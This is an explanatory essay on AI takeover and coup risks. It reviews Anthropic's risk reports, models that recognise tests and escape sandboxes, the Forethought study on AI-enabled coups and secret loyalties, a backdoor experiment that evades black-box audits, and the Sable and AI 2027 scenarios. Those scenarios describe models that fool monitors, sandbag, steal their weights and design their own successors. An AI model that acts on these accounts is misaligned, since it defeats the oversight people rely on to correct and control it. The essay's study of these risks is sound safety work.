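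An earlier exercise came closer to testing Claim 5. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers, working inside Anthropic and playing the role of a misbehaving model, defeated the company's monitors with modest effort. It also reports that doing this would have been very hard for the models of the time.

Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, has published two criticisms of how companies reason about these risks. One, a post about the April update, questions Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. That conclusion depends on the assessment being one that would probably have caught a coherently misaligned model. The post's writer thinks that current assessments are not yet critical, because a model with Mythos Preview's abilities seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. On this view, Anthropic's rating may have been right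 even if the assessment supported it less than the company believed.

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes a different problem, in which a model behaves well in testing but becomes misaligned later, while people are using it, and may then pass the change on to other copies. According to the post, Anthropic's Mythos report is the only one by an AI company to discuss this explicitly for a particular model, and the risk is likely to grow as models keep more information from one task to the next. Behaviour has since spread in roughly this way among OpenAI's agents, through a message board. An assessment of a single agent before it joined the board might have found little wrong with it.

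Zvi is more favourable to Anthropic. He expected little from these reports but now says he was wrong, because the company disclosed alarming mistakes that it could have kept to itself. His view of the August report is moderately positive, provided that Anthropic has not left out the worst. He had also accepted its judgement of Mythos Preview. But his *Claude Mythos* argued that a smarter model could use fairly simple means to get through all the evaluations, if it settled on those means during training before anyone noticed. He thought this might not be unlikely when the time came. He also doubts that a sufficiently capable model would turn out well even if it passed every test honestly. Better detection of concealment would not answer this more basic objection.

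### Models that recognise a test

The intrusions by Claude show that a model can behave worse when it believes it is being tested, although the usual worry is that a model that detects a test will behave better than it would elsewhere. In the case that Rep. Casar's office discusses, Mythos 5 correctly recognised that its next action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real. It then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, which is what Anthropic's partner had told the models in its tests. A model that often suspects a test may therefore be dangerous in real use whenever it wrongly concludes that nothing is at stake.

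Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its newest model, Mythos 5.2, as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In tests that gave models a chance to break out of a deliberately weakened enclosure, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. When UK AISI, the British government's institute, tested a pre-release version, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

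Successful training could explain the fall from 39% to 3.1%, but so could a model having learned when to be careful. The evidence favours successful training, because Mythos 5.2 openly said it suspected it was being tested, which a skilled deceiver would avoid. Opus 5.5 said this less often and still scored almost as well, at 3.3%. If a later model scored as well and never mentioned tests, its score would be harder to interpret, because it might have stopped suspecting tests or only stopped saying so.

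On 2 December the institute's researchers reported a broader trend in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). They found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI models are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. Anthropic's "low" rating for Mythos 5.2 was then less than a month old. If the trend continues, the company will eventually have to defend such a rating without Claim 1, by showing that its safeguards would work against a model that can hide.

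## The study of AI-enabled coups

Anthropic's risk reports mainly cover what a model might do against the company's wishes. An obedient model can also be dangerous if the person giving it orders wants to take over a country. A president, a general or the head of an AI company already has much of the access that a terrorist or a rogue model would have to acquire. But such leaders have usually lacked enough people willing to go along with a takeover.

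### Why coups are hard

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 coup attempts in 94 countries. They define an attempt as an illegal and open effort by the military or other members of the state's elite to remove the chief executive, and count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Of the 457 attempts, 227 (49.7%) succeeded. Europe had 12 attempts, of which four succeeded. A later tally from the same data, in *coups and regimes*, has 491 attempts and 245 successes. Powell and Thyne still update the data, most recently for an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, and expect to revise it substantially soon.

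The 50% success rate, which seems surprisingly high for such a difficult crime, covers only plots that stayed secret long enough to begin. Powell and Thyne excluded plots that never became open attempts because reports of them are unreliable and governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. When they checked earlier lists of coups, they removed 167 entries in which nobody had openly tried to take power. In one, the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers in October 2000 over an alleged plot. Plotters also probably wait until they expect to win, which would help explain why attempts are rare, averaging about one per country every 25 years since 1950.

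A coup is easier to keep secret with fewer accomplices, but a handful of people cannot hold a capital city. They need many others, whom they have not told in advance, to obey or stand aside once the coup begins.

Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power*, explains how plotters get this cooperation. He studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer's best choice depends on what the others do. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that officers find it hard to tell whether a coup is winning, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

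A simple version of the officer's choice shows why expectations matter so much. Suppose an officer doesn't care who governs and believes the coup will succeed with probability *p*. Joining a failed coup would cost the officer *L*, and opposing a successful one would cost *W*. Joining is the safer choice when (1 − *p*)*L* < *pW*, which means when

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *W*).

If joining a failed coup is as bad for an officer as staying out of a successful one, the officer joins whenever success seems more likely than not. Plotters can therefore win by convincing others that they have already won. According to Australian Outlook, Singh calls this "making a fact", and it can involve bluffing senior officers into thinking that most of the army has changed sides. He finds that this matters more than brute force or popularity. Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces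 the idea to Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, meaning things that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. A broadcast creates common knowledge, but private telephone calls do not, even if there are a thousand of them.

A coup needs secrecy only until it begins, and then as much publicity as possible. The planners of a biological attack, by contrast, would want to stay hidden throughout.

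### South Korea in December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea kept his plan to impose martial law secret, but it failed. According to Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, he called 11 cabinet members to his office shortly before he declared martial law on late-night television on 3 December 2024. Several of them testified that he told them his decision without asking for their views. He told nine others too late or not at all. Heavily armed soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly, but lawmakers broke through and voted to repeal the declaration, and the cabinet had to lift it within hours.

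The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. On 9 July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld his seven-year prison sentence for violating the cabinet members' right to deliberate, falsifying the proclamation and using his security forces to resist arrest. He was then also appealing a life sentence for rebellion.

Powell and Thyne would not count Yoon's declaration of martial law as a coup, because they exclude seizures of power by sitting leaders, but it still shows what can defeat one. Yoon had legal command of the armed forces, and almost nobody outside his circle could interfere beforehand. But he then depended on many people to keep a few hundred lawmakers out of parliament. Once the lawmakers had voted in public, everyone involved knew that everyone else knew the declaration had lost its legal force.

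Robots that obeyed only the president might have held the blockade regardless of how the vote went, while robots trained to follow the law might have let the lawmakers in. Much of the best-known study of how AI could change coups is about this difference.

### The Forethought study

In April 2025 the research organisation Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. They consider AI that is better than the best human experts at skills such as strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons development, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. No model at the time could do this. They estimate that if AI used computation as efficiently as the human brain, a company could run millions or billions of copies by 2030.

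They make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power, but they think a leader might start with much smaller aims and consider a coup only when an easy opportunity appeared. If so, the intent in the first premise may come after the skill and access, and a search for people who already have bad intentions would miss such a leader.

### Forces loyal only to a leader

Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. Soldiers often disobey orders to take part in coups, and officials sometimes resign rather than do what they think is wrong. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this check by replacing them with systems that obey one person. To control a country this way, that person would need enough robots and autonomous weapons to fight without human soldiers, or enough AI systems to do officials' work.

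An AI's loyalty to a leader does not have to be secret. In one of the study's examples, a country buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival, and the head of state insists on being obeyed as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but do not specify which takes priority. The leader then has to hide only the intention to give illegal orders. Legislators, judges and officers who learned of it could still have the robots retrained or refuse to buy them.

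Testers could expose the problem by giving the robots unlawful orders in exercises. Nobody may know how the robots would react to a coup, because an army would probably not have trained them for one. A plotter who wanted to find out beforehand would have to run tests or ask an AI adviser, and either could leave a record.

A leader could also use loyal AI without any robots. Davidson and colleagues suggest that it could carry out surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents, which now require many willing government employees. Power would then shift gradually, and there might be no single moment when a parliament could vote to stop it.

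### Hidden loyalties

An AI with a secret loyalty appears to serve its owner or users but advances somebody else's interests. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company. The executive would have the AI systems that do the company's research build a loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to its successor until an army deployed systems that carried it.

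Making AI models secretly loyal to a company executive requires AI that can do most of the company's research, so that the executive does not need human engineers. The models must also be very good at avoiding detection, because the loyalty has to stay hidden through every test. The executive must hide it from employees, outside auditors and the officials who buy the systems, possibly for years. An employee could notice it in the training data or the code, and an auditor might provoke a model into revealing it.

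Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loyalty has to pass through five generations of models and that auditors have a 20% chance of finding it in each. The chance that it goes undetected in all five is 0.8^5, or 33%. But detection should become harder once disloyal models help to build and audit their successors. If the chance of discovery falls to 2% after the first generation, the chance that the loyalty goes undetected rises to 0.8 × 0.98^4, or 74%. The first generation is then the best one to watch, since people and honest models still do much of the building and auditing.

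In 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought that known examples of trained deception were basic and easy to discover. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) described the first test models with a narrow version of a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of a small, freely available model to encourage users with extreme views to take harmful action, but only when this would help one particular politician. The models did so in about 70% of conversations that met these conditions and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants.

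The researchers then audited the models by talking to them, without examining their inner workings. Auditors who knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty never found it, and knowing when the loyalty appeared did not help. When auditors knew which politician the model favoured, between 0% and 17% of its replies revealed the loyalty, depending on the model and the method. An auditor who asked many times could well see such a reply, but the people who checked these results already knew what to look for.

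Inspecting the training data worked better. An AI monitor read samples from three datasets in which harmful examples were a small minority. It gave 15 conversations its highest concern rating, and nine of them were harmful examples. Lamerton and Roger call this kind of monitoring a primary line of defence but warn that a more sophisticated attacker might evade it.

These were small models with a narrow behavior, and none of them could plan a coup or adapt its methods to protect its beneficiary. The experiment therefore shows that an outside audit can miss a loyalty, but it doesn't show that anyone can build the flexible kind that Davidson and colleagues describe. Data monitoring worked in the experiment, but it may not work against a coup, because in their account the culprit runs the company and may decide who sees the data. An auditor worried about a coup, however, has few suspects, beginning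 with the company's leaders, and could test for loyalty to each of them.

### Exclusive access to superhuman skill

A small group with much better AI than everyone else might not need loyal armies to seize power. The group's models could plan a political campaign, find weaknesses in a constitution, design weapons, or hack military robots that others had deployed. The models would need superhuman ability in at least some of these areas, and the group would need a large lead over its rivals, who could otherwise defend themselves with equally good AI.

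Davidson and colleagues expect access to the most capable AI to narrow, both between companies and within them. Rising costs may leave fewer companies at the frontier, and a government might merge the remaining projects into one. Inside a company, executives could restrict a dangerous model to a few people for good security reasons and exempt themselves. The study cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, in the four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress at recent rates. In that case, a project a few months ahead of its rivals would have an enormous lead in capability.

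The group would have to hide what its best models could do, and what it was asking them to do, from employees, rivals and the government. Reports on unreleased models could reveal their capabilities, and records of who used how much computing power could reveal what the group was using them for. Hiding this would be hardest if employees from several teams had the same access as the executives and could see what the models could do.

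The three mechanisms also reinforce one another. The study describes a hypothetical US government project in 2030 whose director, Nathan Reeves, replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests building secret loyalties into all later systems, and the military buys those systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House. He needs no human accomplices, so the coup can't leak in the usual ways.

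### The parallel with a takeover by AI

Davidson and colleagues note that an AI with secret loyalties would closely resemble one that schemes to take power for itself. In both cases, the model passes its tests while hiding its real aim, gains influence as people deploy it, and acts once they can no longer stop it. Auditing, secure computer systems and careful monitoring of AI research help against both.

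One difference between a secret loyalty and scheming is that a person has to put the loyalty into the model, while a scheming model would acquire its aim by accident during training. That person may leave suspicious data, altered code or a record of instructions, none of which need exist when a harmful aim arises by accident. The kind of monitoring that worked for Lamerton and Roger might therefore find a secret loyalty but miss a scheming model's aim.

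A human plotter also starts with advantages that an AI lacks. Soldiers and officials are used to obeying a president, and an executive can order changes to a model without hacking anything. But a coup built around one person can fail if that person is arrested, dies or changes their mind, a weakness that an AI able to copy itself would not have.

Aligning AI to be perfectly obedient would remove the risk that a model acts for itself, but it would also make the model a better tool for someone plotting a coup. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argued much the same about misuse in general. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the two dangers might also combine, with a person staging a coup using models that only seem loyal and then losing power to them.

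### Safeguards

The study first proposes that AI models should obey the law and refuse to help with coups or secret loyalties. It also recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers whose systems don't all rest on the same company's models. No one person should command enough autonomous weapons to seize power. Large groups of weapons could require several people's approval before acting, and each weapon could have an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement. The researchers more tentatively suggest that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens.

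To enforce the rules, a company would divide the work of building a model between teams, have several people review the code, and keep a digital fingerprint of the finished model to detect any later change. These controls have to work against the company's most senior people, which is unusual in computer security. The company would also give auditors, legislators of all major parties and many employees access to its AI capabilities, or at least information about them.

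Wide access to AI abilities conflicts with the safeguards against biological and cyber misuse, which depend on keeping dangerous abilities away from most people. Davidson and colleagues would therefore set access separately for each ability. They would share strategic skills widely, give hacking skills first to those who defend important systems, and restrict military skills while having several public bodies oversee their use. Biological skills fit best with the military ones, since a legislator can check a company's work on them without being able to use the model.

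They also want models to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. No agent is known to have reported the break-in at Hugging Face to a human, which gives some reason to doubt that models would raise such alerts without specific training.

A leader on the way to seizing power could remove many of these protections. The researchers accept this but reply that no leader can remove all of them alone, and that cheap, widely accepted protections are harder to abolish. They add that even powerful people have reason to want protection from one another. This is more convincing before anyone has a clear lead, so the timing of the safeguards matters a great deal.

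### Objections to the study

According to the study, plotters can seize a modern state by controlling only part of its armed forces if they can keep the rest from intervening, as some past coups did with a few battalions. This is possible even though courts, regional governments, companies and armed services all have some power of their own. Singh's work supports this. For example, ten commanders might each be willing to join a coup after seeing a different number of units on its side, from one to ten. If the plotters start with no units, nobody joins. If they have a single robot unit, the most willing commander joins, which persuades the next, and eventually all ten do. But if even the most willing commanders wait to see four units, starting with three robot units persuades nobody to join.

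This reply explains how a small force could seize a state, but not how it would keep one. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the new rulers hold power for just a week. *coups and regimes* counts 23 attempts in Bolivia since 1950, 11 of them successful, so a successful coup can often be reversed. To satisfy the fifth premise, Davidson and colleagues have to assume that AI can also replace the workers who might strike and the supporters who might turn on the new ruler. That is a much larger task than surrounding a parliament and would take longer, perhaps long enough for opponents to organise.

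The study treats a single dominant project as the most dangerous case, but rivals will also have AI. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new leading model, so neither was dominant. Davidson and colleagues reply that rivals could fall behind quickly once AI automates research, and that the risk remains serious even with several similar companies. The second point is right if the plotter is a head of state who uses AI that the army has already bought. If robots surrounded a parliament, even an excellent model from a rival would be of little use unless somebody had already used it to find the flaw in the robots. But rivals are probably the best protection against a plot that depends on exclusive access.

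A related doubt is whether skill can create legitimacy, the belief that a ruler has the right to govern. Yoon had won an election and commanded the army, yet a vote defeated him because ministers and soldiers treated it as binding. The researchers reply that a popular leader could use AI to weaken institutions gradually while keeping the appearance of legality, and that a ruler with loyal machines would need less consent. A similar vote would stop a ruler with an automated army only if the machines also treated it as binding. An AI that could persuade millions of people might gain its user some legitimacy, but the researchers say it is not clear how much better than humans AI will be at politics.

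### Government and military use by late 2026

Davidson and colleagues expect armed forces, which adopt new technology slowly, to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but they think competition or war could rush the decision. They also think a group with exclusive access to advanced AI might build its own weapons or hack existing ones. Slow adoption would leave fewer autonomous weapons to hack, and a secret weapons factory would need materials, energy and space that people could notice. Military caution is therefore a good reason to expect a delay, but it offers less protection if a war breaks out.

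In May 2026 Lamerton and Roger wrote that governments and AI developers were increasingly using AI in national security, policy and the development of new models. This use is still far from what the study describes, since no country has replaced its soldiers or civil servants with machines. A leader who wanted to seize power in late 2026 would need human cooperation, much as Yoon did. Models that advise officials could do harm sooner, because a model with a hidden loyalty could distort a government's decisions without any official being replaced. Anthropic's risk reports include the distortion of government decisions as one pathway to harm.

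Automation has probably gone furthest inside the AI companies, where a hidden loyalty would probably begin, according to the study. But Anthropic estimated in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, which suggests that human researchers still do much of the work and that an executive who wanted to build in a loyalty would have to get it past them.

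## Two takeover scenarios and their critics

The Forethought study describes AI helping a person take power, but the two best-known AI takeover stories don't depend on such a person. In both, an AI hides its plans, carries out a biological attack and ends up controlling what governments used to control. One is the "Sable" story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The other is the "race" ending of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), whose lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI.

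Kokotajlo and his co-authors aimed for predictive accuracy and offered their story as their best guess about the next few years. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II*, the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that their Sable story "isn't a prediction". They think any particular path to disaster is unlikely and are confident only about the outcome.

### The Sable story

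SuperSummary's study guide *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* retells the story. Sable is a new model from a fictional company, Galvanic. It has a long-term memory, performs better the more machines it runs on, and reasons in lists of numbers instead of words. Galvanic tests it overnight on hard mathematical problems, running it for 16 hours on 200,000 specialised chips. The company's alarms, meant to detect any thought of escape, worked on earlier models. But within an hour Sable's thinking has changed so much that the alarms no longer recognise such thoughts.

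AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes on a video version, quotes the book's estimate that Sable produces over a trillion of these lists that night. If each list equalled one English word, a person would need 14,000 years to think that many words. Even if Sable had reasoned in English, Galvanic would have needed other models to do most of the reading.

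Sable has no internet access during the test, but it knows that Galvanic will train it the next morning on the reasoning behind its answers. While it works, it repeats certain thoughts so that the training will strengthen them. It solves only a few modest problems. It could have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem still open when the book appeared, but that would have drawn attention. The engineers are pleased with the results, unknowingly train the planted thoughts into the model, and release it to corporate customers days later.

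Copies of Sable on the customers' networks then work together to steal the file that contains the model. They also obtain 2,000 chips by some mixture of theft, fraud and blackmail, so that one copy can run unmonitored. This part of the story assumes that Sable is highly skilled at hacking, and the oversight that fails is ordinary computer security. Sable avoids making itself smarter because it does not know how to do so without changing its goals. Instead, it breaks into Galvanic and replaces a smaller model, Sable-mini, with its own version, which Galvanic releases to the public. Over the next few months, its copies earn money as remote workers, befriend lonely people, supply criminals, look for ways into biological laboratories and sabotage rival AI companies. Some military laboratories stay out of reach because their networks have no outside connection.

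Sable carries out a biological attack because it might face a rival AI. It wants to weaken human control but still needs people to keep the machines running, so the attack leaves most people alive but dependent on treatments that Sable-mini designs. The authorities arrest a researcher. Within six months, a tenth of humanity is dead and every advanced chip in the world is running Sable-mini. Sable does not have to trick anyone to get the chips, because refusing would mean letting patients die.

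Robots gradually replace the people who have died. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands how it works well enough to improve itself while keeping its goals, and it soon becomes far more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would probably kill the remaining humans on purpose, though those humans might instead die as a side effect of industry that heats the planet until the oceans boil.

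Sable's memory, its way of combining machines and its wordless reasoning all went beyond the leading models of the time. AI in Context's video version makes Sable more like a scaled-up current model, which reasons in words and runs as many separate copies. The video's writers argue that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough. They may be right, but the change removes the book's explanation for why the alarms fail, and a Sable that reasoned in words would need another way to get past a monitor that reads them. Kokotajlo and his co-authors concede that their own story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if the AIs still reasoned in mostly honest English.

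### The race ending of *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, the leading American company is the fictional OpenBrain, which uses each generation of its AI to build the next. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, follows a few months behind.

| Stage | Capability assumed | Oversight that fails | Access people grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 (Agent-2) | Nearly matches top experts at research engineering; might survive alone if it escaped | Company security, when China steals the model | Thousands of copies do AI research |
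| Spring and summer 2027 (Agent-3) | Beats the best human programmers; reasons in numbers instead of words | Honesty training, which works only where researchers can check the answers | 200,000 copies write the company's code |
| Autumn 2027 (Agent-4) | Beats any human at AI research | Agent-3, which cannot follow Agent-4's work, and then a human committee | The company's cybersecurity and the design of Agent-5 |
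| End of 2027 (Agent-5) | Far beyond any human at AI research, and better than any group of people at office politics | Older models, which are obsolete or on Agent-5's side | Direct contact with cabinet members, powerful legislators and military leaders |
| 2028 (Agent-5) | Far beyond top human geniuses in every field | Officials, who almost always accept its advice | The armed forces, and factories making a million robots a month |
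| 2029 to 2030 (Consensus-1) | Combines the American and Chinese AIs | International monitors, who watch the new model replace the old one but cannot tell what it wants | Land and factories around the world |

OpenBrain, unlike Galvanic, notices warning signs. Agent-3 finds that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when random noise is added to its internal activity, as if it had been putting effort into doing the work badly. Probes of that activity suggest that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and takeover when its task gives it no reason to. Each finding could have an innocent explanation. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, and a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. The government then sets up a joint oversight committee with the company. DeepCent is only two months behind, and the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

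This may be the least far-fetched step in either story. OpenAI's staff saw their agents' message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but testing continued. In the story's other ending, OpenBrain returns to models whose reasoning people can read and catches the misalignment, but a small committee ends up with power over humanity's future.

After the vote, Agent-5 could plausibly stage a coup, but people could still shut it down, so it gains influence by giving excellent advice and breaks rules only when it is extremely sure it won't be caught. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say the plot would make sense even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart each warn their own side about the other's new weapons, then negotiate a peace that puts a shared successor, Consensus-1, in charge. The biological attack comes in mid-2030,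 when the AI could already defeat humanity in any fight.

Sable uses the attack to gain control of a world that could still resist, while Consensus-1 uses it to remove people who have already lost control. Consensus-1's success therefore depends much less on the attack than on the years of misplaced trust before it.

### What the authors have revised

Kokotajlo and his co-authors have mainly changed their dates. They chose 2027 because it was the single most likely year for human-level AI, but according to *AI 2027* their median estimates at publication ranged from 2028 to 2035. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) estimates that AI was progressing at roughly 70 to 90% of the story's pace. At 75%, a leading company would have an "automated coder" in mid-2027, defined as AI so useful for programming that the company would rather dismiss its human programmers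 than give up the AI.

A second method gives a somewhat later date. Kokotajlo estimates that AI doubles the speed of programmers at leading companies, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months,

or until about spring 2028.

They also admit that some predictions were wrong. China does not seem to have merged its AI projects, as the story predicted it would by mid-2026. The story also predicted that OpenBrain would be protected against insiders and criminal gangs by then, but the authors now think that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is secure against current AI agents. Without a merger in China, the race is less intense than they imagined, but the weaker security makes it easier for an AI to gain access.

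In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a recommendation in story form. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task) by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the group gives this plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo thinks it would still carry about a 15% risk of total catastrophe.

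Yudkowsky and Soares had less to revise because they gave no dates. They compare humanity to someone playing chess against Stockfish, a program that beats every human player. We can predict that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves. The comparison is persuasive about skill but assumes a fair starting position. A good player can beat Stockfish if it starts with enough pieces missing, and Sable, the AI in their scenario, starts with no money, no machines of its own and no internet connection.

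Critics object that the book does not prove the disaster it predicts. A review in Lawfare calls the central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman one. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on vague theory, parables and the Sable story instead of evidence. The Sable story does show how the parts of a takeover could fit together, but one path that Yudkowsky and Soares themselves consider improbable does not show that most paths end in disaster.

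### When an AI would choose to seek power

Both scenarios also assume that the AI would want to take over. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), asks when trying to take over would be a rational choice for the AI. It would have to be able to make plans, stick to them, and consider takeover as an option. It would also have to care about results in the world over a long enough period. An AI that cares only about fetching coffee in the next five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes months.

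An AI that meets these conditions still has to prefer takeover to its best peaceful alternative. Carlsmith's factors fit into a rough formula. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *V* the value the AI places on success, after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the steps needed, such as lying or killing. Let *F* be the value it places on a failed attempt, and *B* the value of cooperating. It prefers to try when *pV* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *B*, which means when

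*p* > (*B* − *F*) / (*V* − *F*).

With *V* set at 100 and the other values invented, the thresholds are these:

| Value of cooperating (*B*) | Value of failing (*F*) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0 | 95% |
| 60 | −100 | 80% |
| 60 | 0 | 60% |
| 5 | 0 | 5% |

Carlsmith finds that the classic argument for AI risk, which he associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, depends heavily on the premise that some AIs will be able to take over very easily, with a very high chance of success and by many different routes. If *p* is 99%, even an AI in the first row would try, so there is little need to ask how much it fears failure or enjoys cooperating. Having many routes matters too. If developers have given the AI a strong aversion to lying, it can still, with enough options, find a route that does not count as lying by its own definition.

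If takeover is hard, the details of the AI's motives start to matter. Carlsmith cites Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make at least one paperclip and conquers the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. This plan would look much less attractive if it had even a 1% chance of getting the AI shut down and the paperclip destroyed. If the only routes to takeover involved hacking data centres or deceiving people, fairly crude training against those acts might be enough to block them.

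Carlsmith accepts that AIs may eventually be powerful enough for the classic argument to apply. But he thinks the incentives of earlier, weaker AIs also matter a great deal, because they could help people improve safety research and computer security before more powerful ones arrive.

One commenter on his post expects a misaligned AI to place almost no value on peaceful alternatives, because its values would hardly overlap with ours. This matches the last row, where a 5% chance of success is enough. Another commenter argues that even a selfish AI would usually do better by earning money and trading, because war is wasteful, other AIs would resist a conqueror, and the AI could lose everything if it failed. The reply was that an AI might gain control without breaking the law, for instance by lobbying for permission to do things that turn out to be ruinous. Agent-5 gets most of its power roughly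 this way.

The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. An AI that cooperates today can still attempt a takeover next year with better odds, as in the treacherous turn, so the difficulty of a takeover may only delay it. But waiting is risky for the AI if its developers might change its goals or replace it with a model that has different ones. Agent-4 avoids this risk because OpenBrain lets it design its own successor. If a company didn't let a model do this work, a model with bad aims would have much less to gain by waiting.

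### What human extinction would require

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND examined how difficult the last stage would be. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to humanity's survival. They then looked at nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate damage to the climate.

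The researchers could not rule out extinction, but they thought it would be extremely hard to cause because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. They thought existing nuclear arsenals would probably not be enough. A disease would probably leave survivors in isolated places, so the AI would have to follow it with further attacks. They concluded that an AI would need to do four things: have the objective of causing extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, get human help and conceal its actions for long enough, and keep running without people to maintain it. They also expected most routes to take a long time, which would give people a chance to notice and respond.

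This is a strong objection to the idea that a clever model could wipe out humanity from a single laboratory. It is weaker against these two stories, because the AI spends most of each one acquiring the last three items on RAND's list. Both AIs wait for robots that can replace human workers, and Consensus-1 sends drones after the survivors of its attack. The first item may not be necessary, since the boiling oceans in the Sable story could kill everyone as a by-product of an AI pursuing another goal. A takeover also does not require extinction. By the end of 2027 in the race ending, almost nobody has died, but people have probably lost their last chance to control their own future.

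### Defenders also gain from AI

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts much more of the premise. In *My response to AI 2027* (Vitalik, 2025), he objects that the story gives one AI enormous new powers while everyone else's ability to protect themselves stays roughly where it is today. In the story, doctors can cure most diseases by 2029, and he argues that such a world should also be much better at detecting and stopping an engineered outbreak. He also expects AI to help defenders in computer security find flaws before attackers can use them. People could use their own AI advisers to protect themselves from manipulation.

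Vitalik concludes that people should spread defensive technology widely, and he distrusts plans that rely on making one well-meaning project dominant. His argument requires that local authorities outside Consensus-1's control, whether human or AI, still provide some of the world's physical security.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted the essay on LessWrong to annotate it. In the discussion that followed, one reply was that good defences against hacking and disease would not save a country such as France, which would also have to defeat a robot army built by the world's two largest economies. Another was that AI would design most of the defences, so if the best AIs had already allied against people, they could leave out or weaken any defence that would stop them.

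These replies hold for the story's world of 2029, but they assume that every leading AI is misaligned and that the AIs can strike a deal. If several independent AIs were about equally capable and even one worked honestly for its users, it could warn them about a missing defence. It therefore matters how far ahead the leader is. In August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the best Chinese models roughly four to six months behind the American ones. That gap is small at the current pace, but it would be very large if AI began doing a year's research every week, as Agent-4 does.

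Defenders would have less time in the Sable story, where the attack comes within about a year of the model's release, before anyone has built much protection. Sable also sabotages the companies that might have produced a rival. Vitalik's argument is a good reason to build defences early, but it is less reassuring if an attack comes before they are ready.

### Capability, power and access

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the idea that very capable AI would soon become powerful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A model may score very well on tests and still have no control over a bank, a power station or an army. They expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how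 they work. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes could kill people.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI would have to prove itself in many minor jobs before anyone gave it an important one, and that most dangerous systems would fail along the way. They also doubt that competition always rewards recklessness. They note that Waymo did well with a strong safety record while less careful driverless car companies left the business. They recommend familiar protections, such as giving a system no more permissions than it needs, monitoring it, and installing fail-safes that work even if it misbehaves.

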